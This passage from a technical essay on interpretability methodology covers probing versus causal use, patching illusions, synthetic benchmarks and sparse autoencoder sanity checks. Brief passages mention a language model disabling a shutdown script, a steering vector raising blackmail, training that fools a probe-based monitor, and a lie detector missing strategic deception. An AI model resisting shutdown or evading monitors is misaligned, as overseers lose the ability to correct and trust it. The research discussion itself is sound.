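This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the training data paired each piece of code with a mismatched explanation, so the models were partly doing what they had learned to do. The example does show that a model can use information for one output but not another, since the same model got the tags right and the prose wrong. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a similar split in written-out reasoning. A probe could read the answer from the hidden states, and an exploratory intervention strongly affected which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. An earlier attempt, which steered along the probe's gradient, had failed a check set in advance, so the paper draws no causal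 conclusion from it.

### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Interventions can also produce the opposite error, making a direction that the network does not normally use appear to control its output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when an experimenter patches only the part of a state along one direction.

Their toy network copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden numbers:

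*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), output = 0 · *h*₁ + 2 · *h*₂ + 1 · *h*₃

Only *h*₃ carries the signal to the output, since *h*₂ is zero for every input and the output does not depend on *h*₁. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the same effect on the output as changing the input to 5, although *h*₃ still holds its old value of 1.

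The direction combines *h*₁, which differs between the runs but does not affect the output, with *h*₂, which affects the output but never differs. Patching along their diagonal uses the difference in *h*₁ to set *h*₂ to a value that no input produces. By the definition of use given earlier, the test is invalid because it changes something in the state besides the property.

Makelov and colleagues argue that this is common in the MLP layers of transformers, whose activations can vary in many ways that don't affect the rest of the network. One of their examples uses GPT-2 on sentences in which John gives something to Mary. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that appeared to encode the order of the two names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. By contrast, the direction they found for the same information in the residual stream passed further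 tests of its role, and they consider patches there less prone to the illusion.

The inventors of DAS were among those who objected. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how the network distributes information. They also point out that the patches in GPT-2's MLP layers produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time, and they read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The evidence for an illusion was a shift in the relative scores of the two names, a much weaker effect than a changed answer.

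Their other objection concerns the test for illusions, which removes from the direction whatever the next layer ignores and checks whether patching along the rest works equally well. In the toy network, they apply it to *h*₃, the one number that carries the signal. The reduced patch changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a correct answer. However, this result depends on leaving the reduced direction shorter than length one. If the direction is rescaled to length one, the patch gives 5 and *h*₃ passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, so the test cannot detect the problem in the toy network, even though the network illustrates it well.

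A successful patch does not establish that the network normally uses the patched direction. Comparing patched states with ordinary ones would expose the problem in the toy case, because no input sets *h*₂ to 2. For Llama, Emneby and colleagues rely on a different safeguard, copying only values that occur naturally along the direction. This is not enough, because the toy patch does that too. Their intervention does have the advantage of acting on the residual stream.

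### Probe accuracy and grammar in 32 models

If networks use the grammatical structure that probes find, models in which probes can read that structure more accurately might also be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 openly available models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5.

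Three kinds of probe were trained to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The structural probe is a linear map that makes the squared distance between two words match the number of links between them. The orthogonal structural probe does the same with a rotation and a separate scale for each dimension. The head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on. Accuracy is the share of links that the probe gets right.

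The study measured behaviour with BLiMP, a test of English grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, grouped into 13 phenomena. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

None of the probes predicted overall BLiMP accuracy to a statistically significant degree. The adjusted R², the share of variance explained after a correction for chance, was 0.049 for the structural probe, 0.035 for the orthogonal one and −0.033 for the head-word probe. The only significant relationship for an individual phenomenon was between the two structural probes and accuracy on anaphor agreement (the matching of words such as "himself" to their antecedents), with adjusted R² values of 0.27 and 0.36.

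Agarwal and colleagues doubt even that result because a control probe predicted BLiMP accuracy on irregular word forms. They had trained this probe to estimate how similar the GloVe vectors of two words of the same grammatical category are, rather than to recover syntax. A single correlation between a probe and a test is therefore poor evidence that the probed structure explains the behaviour.

Their conclusion that probing does not predict performance at all is stronger than the comparison across models supports. With 32 models, the structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.57. This interval is compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. The head-word probe's correlation was almost exactly zero, with an interval from about −0.35 to 0.35.

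Comparisons within each model do not have this limitation. For four difficult sets, the researchers checked whether the probe found the one link that matters, such as the link between a subject and its verb. In three of the four, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40–60% of pairs in most models, which is about the rate expected if their results were unrelated. If the probe were right 70% of the time and the model 60%, they would agree 54% of the time by chance. For whole sentences, only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores on the pairs they got right.

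The study included no interventions, so it does not show that the models ignore the structure that the probes find. A model might use the link between subject and verb but fail for another reason, or store that link in a form that these probes miss. But a higher probe score was not a reliable sign of better grammar. This weakens the similar inference, in a planted-signal experiment, that a model performs better when an intervention improves readability.

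### What the model learned and what the probe learned

A probe can also score highly by doing some of the computation itself. Control tasks with random labels test for this, but they remove all structure from the task. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) use a control that keeps the structure and changes only the meaning.

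Researchers trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs that move a robot around a grid. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and the grids that result from running it, but never the positions in between. The model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples. As it wrote each command, probes on its hidden states could read the robot's intermediate position, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle.

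The probe may succeed because the model keeps track of the robot, or because the model's states merely record the commands and the probe learns to execute them. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the hidden states and changed what the commands mean. Under the "flip" rules, "turn left" means "turn right" and vice versa. Under the "adversarial" rules, every command has a new meaning. They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new rules and trained new probes to predict this from the original states. If the states only record the commands, a probe should learn any set of rules about equally well.

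| Probe | Original rules | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All three probes were more accurate on the rules the model was trained on, so a list of commands alone does not explain the results. But the largest probe lost only 1.7 points under the flip rules and 6.2 under the adversarial rules. Most of its 82.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the model, because a probe that size can do nearly as well on rules the model never encountered.

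A drop in accuracy could also mean that the new rules are simply harder to learn. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, set out when the comparison is fair. Let A(M, P) be the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on the rules P, using a model trained on the rules M. For true rules T and alternative rules R, they require

A(R, R) ≥ A(T, T) and A(T, R) ≥ A(R, T)

The alternative rules must be at least as easy for probes as the true ones, both when the model learned the rules being probed and when it learned the other set. If both conditions hold and A(T, T) − A(T, R) is positive, part of the accuracy must come from what the model learned. The experimenter can measure this difference without training a second language model. Checking the two conditions directly would require a second model, but here symmetry is enough, because the alternative rules permute "move", "turn left"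 and "turn right", and one assignment should be no easier than another for a model that has never seen the language. Jin and Rinard note that the baselines in their earlier work on the grid world did not meet the conditions.

Correcting the scores can reverse a comparison. The training programs had six to ten commands. A one-layer MLP probe for the robot's state after that many commands was about 48% accurate, with about 12 points due to the model. For shorter and longer programs, whose results the model had never seen in training, accuracy was higher, at about 52%, but only about 4 points were due to the model.

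Latent causal probing requires an alternative world in which the training text would have been different. Such a world is easy to construct for a robot but not for parts of speech. The method shows that training gave the hidden states information about the true rules, but not that the model uses this information when it writes a program. In the first grid-world study, probe accuracy and the share of correct programs rose together in the second half of training, with an R² of 0.82 to 0.90 depending on the probe. Since both improve with training, their correlation doesn't show that the model uses the information either.

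### The case for reading information that the model does not use

Defenders of probing can reply that they often don't need to show that the model uses the information a probe reads. A monitor has to detect a property reliably on the inputs it will meet, and it can rely on information that has no effect on the output. On the held-out Markov sequences, the OLS probe was the best instrument for reading the network's beliefs, even though it was useless for changing them. Ananthula and Kumarappan likewise consider readability useful for auditing a model's reasoning, because it shows that the relevant information is present, although it is not a reason to trust the model's explanation.

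The main risk for a monitor is that the correlation it relies on breaks. If a model doesn't use the information that a monitor reads, further training could remove or alter that information without visibly changing the model's behaviour. In the code experiment, increasing the weight of the classifier's loss left the text as unfaithful as before, which suggests that training a model to satisfy a monitor may improve only the monitor's reading. A monitor therefore needs repeated testing, both on new kinds of input and after each round of training. An intervention on the original model would not reveal either problem.

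Probes can also find candidates for an intervention with little compute. Barez and colleagues note that recent studies use interventions to check directions that probes have found. The ridge probes, for example, were fitted only to read the property, yet the best of them came within 30 degrees of the directions that DAS found by optimising the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a more limited success in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. Intervening along an axis between the two kinds of content had its largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to that axis was accurate from layer 0 to layer 15, which narrowed the search but did not single out layer 5. A probe on the full hidden state was accurate at every layer, so it did not narrow the search.

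Whether deleting features changes a model's behaviour also depends on how the experimenter selects them from a probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe for true and false statements into the features of a sparse autoencoder, then deletes selected features to see whether the model's behaviour flips. Selecting features by both their alignment with the probe's weights and how they activate flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone.

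## Which claims a synthetic result supports, and where overreach begins

An experimenter who has planted a signal, run the controls and refitted the probe knows what happened in the vectors she used. That is enough to support some claims, but others, including any claim about performance on a real task, also depend on assumptions that the experiment did not test.

### Claims that follow from the result alone

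The most modest claim a synthetic result can support is that the code works. With a signal of strength 1 in standard normal noise, the highest possible accuracy is 84.1%, so a pipeline that reports 91% on a large new test set has a bug.

Claiming that an instrument can detect a signal of a given size requires more evidence. Truong's dose-response test supported such a claim by placing the detection limit between two planted strengths. The instrument under test can also be a benchmark's scoring rule. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies scoring rules for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a perfect oracle, built from 4,096 of the true planted directions, and to three damaged SAEs with random or shuffled weights. A rule that doesn't rank the oracle above the damaged SAEs does not measure how well an SAE recovers the planted directions.

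One example is enough to show that an effect is possible. Makelov and colleagues used only three hidden numbers to show that a patch can control a network's output through a pathway the network never uses. One example can also refute a general claim. The state (*a*, *b*) refutes the claim that a property is absent whenever no linear probe can read it. The example is artificial, but the claim covers artificial cases too. The example would not refute a narrower claim about trained language models.

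The strongest of these claims is that an effect depends on a factor the experimenter varied. In the Gaussian protocol, doubling the component along *u* raises accuracy if done before the fresh noise is added, but has no effect if done afterwards. The two runs differ only in this order, so the order must explain the result. Such comparisons are rarely possible in a trained language model. Nobody can change how many concepts it stores without changing anything else, which is one reason Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a synthetic benchmark for SAEs with adjustable settings. Even with this control, an experiment establishes the dependence only for the range of values tested.

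### Claims that need more evidence

A synthetic experiment can't show how common an effect is in real models, because the experimenter sets how often the effect occurs. Makelov and colleagues had to argue separately that their illusion is common in the MLP layers of transformers, and the inventors of DAS disputed the evidence from GPT-2.

The size of an effect in a synthetic experiment doesn't necessarily carry over to a real model. Doubling the signal before the noise is added raises accuracy by 3.4 percentage points at signal strength 0.5, 5.4 at strength 1 and 0.2 at strength 4. Predicting the gain in a real model therefore requires first measuring how strong the signal is there.

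Rankings of methods can also change with the settings. At the standard settings of SynthSAEBench, the Matryoshka SAE recovers the planted directions best. When the features vary more in strength from one occurrence to the next, the standard SAE does best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings for a real language model, including the number of features, how much they overlap and how often they occur together. A ranking under one set of settings is therefore weak evidence about which method is better in practice.

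Performance on a real task is further still from what the experiment measured, and it is often the claim that readers care about most.

### Four premises between accessibility and task performance

Suppose an intervention makes a planted signal easier to read, and a paper concludes that it will improve a language model's performance. The conclusion follows if four premises are true:

1. Resemblance: the planted structure is like the real one in every respect that matters to the intervention.
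2. Transfer: the intervention does to the real structure what it did to the planted one.
3. Use: making the property more accessible changes the model's behaviour in the desired direction.
4. Advantage: this change improves the score on the task by more than simpler alternatives do.

If each of the four premises is 80% likely to be true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%. If any premise is false, the argument fails, although the intervention might still help for some other reason. Running the benchmark instead tests the conclusion directly, but if the score doesn't improve, you can't tell from it which premise was false.

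Measurements of a real model's hidden states can show that synthetic data doesn't resemble them. The property might lie along a curve, as the days of the week do in some language models, or the noise might be strongly correlated across directions. Resemblance can also depend on the level of description. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite studies in which the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. In such a case, a synthetic finding about the algorithm could hold in a real model even though a finding about a particular component would not. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) addresses the same problem between language models and proposes criteria for which mechanisms we might expect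 two models to share.

Transfer can fail even when the structures match, because synthetic vectors have no later layers to react to an intervention. In a real transformer, later components partly compensate when attention heads are disabled, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation varies with the input. They compare this to research on zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect is a poor measure of what the region itself contributes. To test transfer, the experimenter applies the intervention to a real model and refits probes at the edited layer and at later ones. If accessibility doesn't change as it did in the synthetic vectors, the result doesn't transfer to that model. Success in one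 real setting isn't conclusive either, since Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention on an identified mechanism may work in one setting and fail in another.

The premise about use is false if refitted probes decode the property better but the model's output doesn't improve. The previous section described models that represented an answer almost perfectly but often failed to state it. Similarly, according to Hu and colleagues, researchers can decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

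The last premise is false if a simple baseline does equally well. In an example from Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a language model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, and a clearer prompt was enough to stop this behavior.

Transportability, a theory in causal inference, describes when a conclusion from one population holds in another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it could explain some well-known failures in interpretability, such as edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) asks researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Stating assumptions would also help with synthetic experiments, because readers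 could then check them.

### A close match that fails on new data

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a simplified model can match the original on every available test and still diverge from it on new kinds of input.

Two-layer transformers were trained on sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep, and tested on whether they closed a bracket with the right type when the opening bracket was at least ten positions back. The models were perfect on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, nearly perfect on new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

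The researchers then simplified the second attention layer, which attends to the most recent unclosed bracket. Attention compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one. The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, found the directions along which these vectors varied most, and projected all keys and queries onto those directions. With only four directions, the simplified model almost always made the same prediction as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect. Agreement on familiar patterns therefore did not show that the four directions contain everything the layer uses.

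The leading directions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, which is enough for easy sequences. Friedman and colleagues suggest that harder sequences depend on features that explain less of the variance. But in the Markov network of the previous section, a direction with almost no variance made the probe's result misleading and had no effect on the output. The variance along a direction is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses it.

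Another simplification put all attention on the single highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplified model can thus make the real one look worse or better than it is, so researchers can't correct for the error with a standard adjustment.

The researchers also checked whether the bracket results hold on more realistic data. They trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, with brackets nested at most three deep. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, as the bracket experiment would suggest. But deeper nesting in Java made no discernible difference. The researchers attribute this to the surrounding text, which in code written by people also helps to predict which bracket comes next. The gap was largest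 for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one attention head, which appears to copy earlier text, reduced agreement with the original to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unseen languages.

The experiment on the artificial language was enough to refute the general claim that a simplified model that matches the original on familiar data will also match it on new data. It did not reliably predict which changes in real code would cause mismatches, and only the experiment on real code could reveal that. Both experiments used small models and simplified one component at a time, so they don't show how large the gaps would be in a current language model.

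Later work on larger models has run into related problems. Because SAE features are interpretable, Google DeepMind expected classifiers built from a few of them to hold up better on new kinds of data, but the classifiers mostly did not. Joshi and colleagues cite circuits that explained a behaviour on the test set but were brittle when the inputs changed.

### Does failure under ideal conditions predict failure in practice?

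A negative result seems to need fewer premises than a positive one. SAEs rest on the assumption that each concept corresponds to a direction in the hidden states, which is true by construction in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design that fails even there is unlikely to work on a real language model, where the assumption may be false. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test. On this argument, the synthetic data doesn't have to resemble the real data as long as it is easier.

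A method's failure on synthetic data implies that it will fail on real data only if the synthetic data is easier in every respect that affects the method. Satisfying the method's main assumption makes the data easier in only one respect. The inference also requires that making the data harder in some respect never helps the method.

The Gaussian model shows how the argument can fail. The eraser described earlier had to estimate a signal of strength 0.5 from 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions. Its assumptions held, since the signal lay along one direction, but it lowered the best attainable accuracy only from 69.1% to 67.3%. If a real model's states varied along only 20 directions, with the same signal and the same noise in each direction, the squared error in the estimated direction would be 50 times smaller, and the deletion would lower the best attainable accuracy to 55.4%. An experimenter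 who rejected the eraser after the synthetic test would be wrong about the real model.

Real states could well be easier to read in this way. Reblitz-Richardson found that a single entry held 59% of the variance in one language model. Correlated noise can also make a signal easier to read, as it did in the Gaussian protocol.

SynthSAEBench may not be easier than a language model in every respect. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, but the recommended SAE has room for only 4,096. When an SAE is too narrow, minimising the reconstruction error encourages it to mix several features into one direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because SAEs for language models are also narrower than the number of true features, and they regard the mixing as the problem to solve. That is a sensible way to make the benchmark realistic, but a lower-bound test has to be easy. They also estimate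 that the features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. If the real model has far fewer features than that, the benchmark is harder in this respect.

The benchmark does not meet the requirement that harder data never helps. When the features varied more in strength, the SAEs recovered the features' directions better but were worse at detecting when a feature was present.

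Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, not the hypothesis that concepts are directions. Their result weakens one argument against the hypothesis. SAEs are imperfect even when every feature is a direction, so their imperfections in language models are not good evidence that the features there are something else. But the hypothesis could still be partly false in language models, and this could make the SAEs' results worse. Imperfect recovery also does not mean that an SAE is useless, since a task may need only some of the features.

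A failure would be much stronger evidence against a method if every factor were at its easiest: no overlap between features, no correlations, unlimited data and an SAE as wide as the list of features. If the method succeeds there, the experimenter can make one factor harder at a time to find out which one makes it fail, then try to measure that factor in a real model.

### The case for toy models and the case against stopping there

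A toy model is most useful when the quantity of interest is impractical to measure in a real model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe such a case in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability researchers.

A network can store more features than it has dimensions if it lets their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so reading one feature returns its own value minus half of each of the others:

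| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reading 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Reading 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The −0.5 entries are interference weights. They connect unrelated features, and the network would do at least as well without them. Someone tracing how a network's features influence one another would like to ignore these weights, but can't always recognise them by their size. One way to identify them is to remove each weight and measure whether the network gets worse. But current tools find tens of millions of features in a large model, and the number of possible connections grows with the square of that number, so testing them all isn't feasible.

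In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, Olah and colleagues could measure the effect of every weight. They trained two copies from different random seeds and found that the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Researchers in an earlier Anthropic study had found a similar pattern in two small language models but could only suspect the cause, which is known in the toy model. Olah and colleagues also used the toy model to score four low-compute rules for finding the useful weights, such as picking the largest ones.

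Olah and colleagues describe weak points in the comparison. They stopped training the toy model early because this made it look more like the language model. Their first version also lacked an important difficulty found in the language model, where some useful weights were no larger than the interference weights. They had to search through many settings to build a toy model with this overlap, and the similarity disappeared when they trained it to completion. A toy model adjusted until it looks right shows that interference can produce the pattern, but something else might be producing it in the language model. They ask readers to place low confidence in all their claims, and propose computing the compute-intensive measure for a small number of weights in a large model, which would test the resemblance directly.

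Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind is more sceptical. The team recommends starting research in settings that are likely to matter for future systems, and excludes toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models with planted behaviours. It argues that researchers in such artificial settings can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. The team accepts that great projects are possible there, but holds them to a higher standard, requiring a convincing goal and a task that measures progress towards it. The prediction that validates a finding should also be about behaviour. Showing that a vector makes a model resort to blackmail more often is better evidence than showing that an SAE feature looks meaningful and has some causal effect.

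This advice came from the team's work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. The team improved how well SAEs reconstruct hidden states, but could not say what a given reconstruction error meant for anything it wanted to do. It now believes that testing SAEs on tasks would have been much faster.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task has the same gap, because it supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail in the cases that matter. The team at Google DeepMind recognises this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that picks up only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning. It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

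The two camps disagree more about how much research should go into toy models than about what those models can show. The DeepMind team itself recommends planting a known truth for some purposes, such as giving a model a hidden goal and asking other researchers to find it. The team's experience with SAEs is a good reason to distrust claims of usefulness that nobody has tested on a task. That experience is a weaker objection to the work on interference weights, because researchers there need to know the right answer before they can compare ways of finding it.

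### One invented result in six sentences

Researchers often overreach in how they word the result of a sound experiment. Joshi and colleagues studied this in a pilot with 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They sorted methods and claims by computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are associations, effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case. They placed phrases such as "is decodable from" on the lowest rung and "mediates" on the middle one. They put "encodes", "represents" and "computes" on the top rung, because readers can take these words to mean that the model works as described and would have behaved differently if it didn't.

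By this standard, 53.5% of the claims were worded more strongly than the method supports, with a 95% interval from 44% to 63%. Excluding cases that depended only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit", reduced the share to 47%. The rate was the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement. These figures are rough because a language model did the initial coding, and seven models that repeated it agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Many researchers also use "encodes" to mean only that the information can be decoded.

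The ladder concerns the kind of evidence, but a synthetic study with excellent evidence from interventions can still overreach by making claims about language models when it tested only its own vectors. In an invented example, a team plants a signal of strength 1 in random vectors, doubles the component along the planted direction, and then adds unit noise along that direction. The team calls the doubling "amplification". A refitted linear probe reaches 81.4% accuracy, compared with 76.0% without the doubling. The table shows increasingly broad claims that a report could make from this result.

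| Sentence | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "In random vectors with a planted signal of strength 1, doubling the component along its direction before adding unit noise raised a refitted linear probe's accuracy from 76.0% to 81.4%." | Nothing |
| "Amplification makes weak signals easier to read." | Other strengths, other kinds of noise and directions that nobody knows in advance |
| "Language models contain weak signals of the kind that amplification helps with." | Resemblance |
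| "Amplification makes grammatical number easier to read from a language model." | Transfer |
| "Amplification helps language models choose the right verb." | Use |
| "Amplification is an effective new way to improve the grammar of language models." | Advantage |

The claim that amplification makes weak signals easier to read is false in general, even for the team's own vectors, because it omits the condition that amplification must happen before the noise is added. Doubling the component after the noise is added leaves accuracy at 76.0%.

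The claim about weak signals in language models depends on something in the model acting like the fresh noise in the synthetic experiment. The best candidate is whatever later layers add to the residual stream along the direction for grammatical number. If they add little along that direction, or if what they add depends on the number itself, the planted vectors are a bad model of it. The claim that amplification makes number easier to read also requires later layers to add the same things after the doubling as before. They may not, because the doubled state has an unusually large component that never occurred in training.

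The team could test these two claims in an afternoon with a small open model, by doubling the component at one layer and refitting a probe several layers later. To test the claim about verbs, the team would need sentence pairs like those in BLiMP and would run the model on them with and without amplification. If the model gets more pairs right with amplification, the team can report the gain for that model and that test. To call amplification an effective way to improve grammar, the team would also have to compare that gain with the gain from rewording the prompt or a little fine-tuning, using the same pairs.

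## Whether synthetic results carry over: the case of sparse autoencoders

Researchers have trained the same kinds of sparse autoencoder on vectors with planted directions and on the hidden states of language models, so we can check whether synthetic results carry over. Two studies from 2026 ran larger synthetic experiments than earlier toy work. Their results disagree about how good one leading design is, even on the same synthetic data.

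### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Superposition works on a large scale because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. The cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.036 in 768. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this room, and a hidden state is a sum

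*h* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ

where each *f* is a feature's direction, each *a* is the strength of that feature in the current input, *m* is much larger than *n*, and most of the strengths are zero.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions and strengths from the hidden states alone. Its encoder turns the state into a long list of numbers called latents, and its decoder turns the latents back into a state:

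*z* = σ(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d

The function σ sets most latents to zero. In the simplest design it is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*_d is a direction that the SAE has learned, and researchers hope that it matches one of the network's features. The standard training loss is

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active latents. Newer designs mostly control the number of active latents, known as L0, in other ways:

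- TopK keeps the *k* largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so that *k* per input are active on average.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero below it.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents, such as the first 128, the first 512 and so on, and each group has to reconstruct the state without the later latents. This pushes general features into the smallest group.
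- Matching pursuit picks the latent that best fits the state, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder.

The three features at 120 degrees from the previous section show that sparsity matters because features interfere less when fewer are active at once. Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the true directions, with ReLU and no biases. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and the decoder returns the exact state. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the reconstruction is only half as long as the state.

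The loss has no term for the true directions. Suppose two features at right angles always occur together, each at strength 1, and the decoder directions have length one. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature has a penalty of 2λ, while one with a single latent along the diagonal has a penalty of √2 · λ, or about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the state perfectly, so the loss is lower for the SAE that merges the features.

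### 3,200 planted directions in 100 dimensions

To generate synthetic activations, the experimenter draws a fixed set of directions, one for each feature. For each activation vector, she randomly chooses which features are active and how strongly, then adds up their directions, each scaled by its strength. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension, compared with about two in most earlier synthetic tests. The features were independent, and the strength of an active feature was usually close to 1.

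In the constant version, every feature was active in 0.625% of the vectors. In the variable version, the probability ranged from about 6% to three in a million, because real features differ greatly in how often they occur. About 20 features were active at a time in both versions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features in the data and the number active at a time.

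The researchers compared two measures. Explained variance is the share of the vectors' variance that the SAE reconstructs. Recovery is the highest cosine between a planted direction and any decoder direction. In the rates below, a cosine above 0.8 counts as a match.

In the constant version, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted directions; BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input. In the variable version, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%.

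An SAE can explain two thirds of the variance with the wrong directions, because even a random dictionary can do so. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the 20 closest to any given vector have an average cosine with it of about 0.28. A short calculation shows that these 20 directions, combined with the best possible weights, account for about 67% of the vector's squared length. The explained variance of the three failing designs is therefore no evidence that they found anything.

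The recovery rates in the variable version count rare and common features equally, but the recovered features were almost all among the most common. Under the stated probabilities, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. TopK may therefore have missed more than half of the features but only about 1% of activations. The designs' explained variance was about the same despite this difference in what they recovered.

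A similar gap occurs with model activations. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares SAEs trained with different random seeds. With limited training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between the directions they learn is still within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

### Partly random autoencoders on a language model

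Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different check for SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 entries. They froze parts of some SAEs at random values and trained the others fully. If a benchmark measures whether an SAE has learned the model's features, the fully trained SAEs should score much higher than the partly frozen ones.

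The experiments used three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. The soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction as long as its cosine similarity with the random starting direction stays at or above 0.8. The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder weights and learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The evaluation included three tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, a language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and a second copy uses the description to predict which new texts activate it. For probing, a linear classifier predicts a concept such as sentiment from the single most informative latent. For editing, the experimenter replaces some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language its people speak.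 The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

The paper's main claim is that the baselines match trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but no single baseline achieved all three scores. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

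| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
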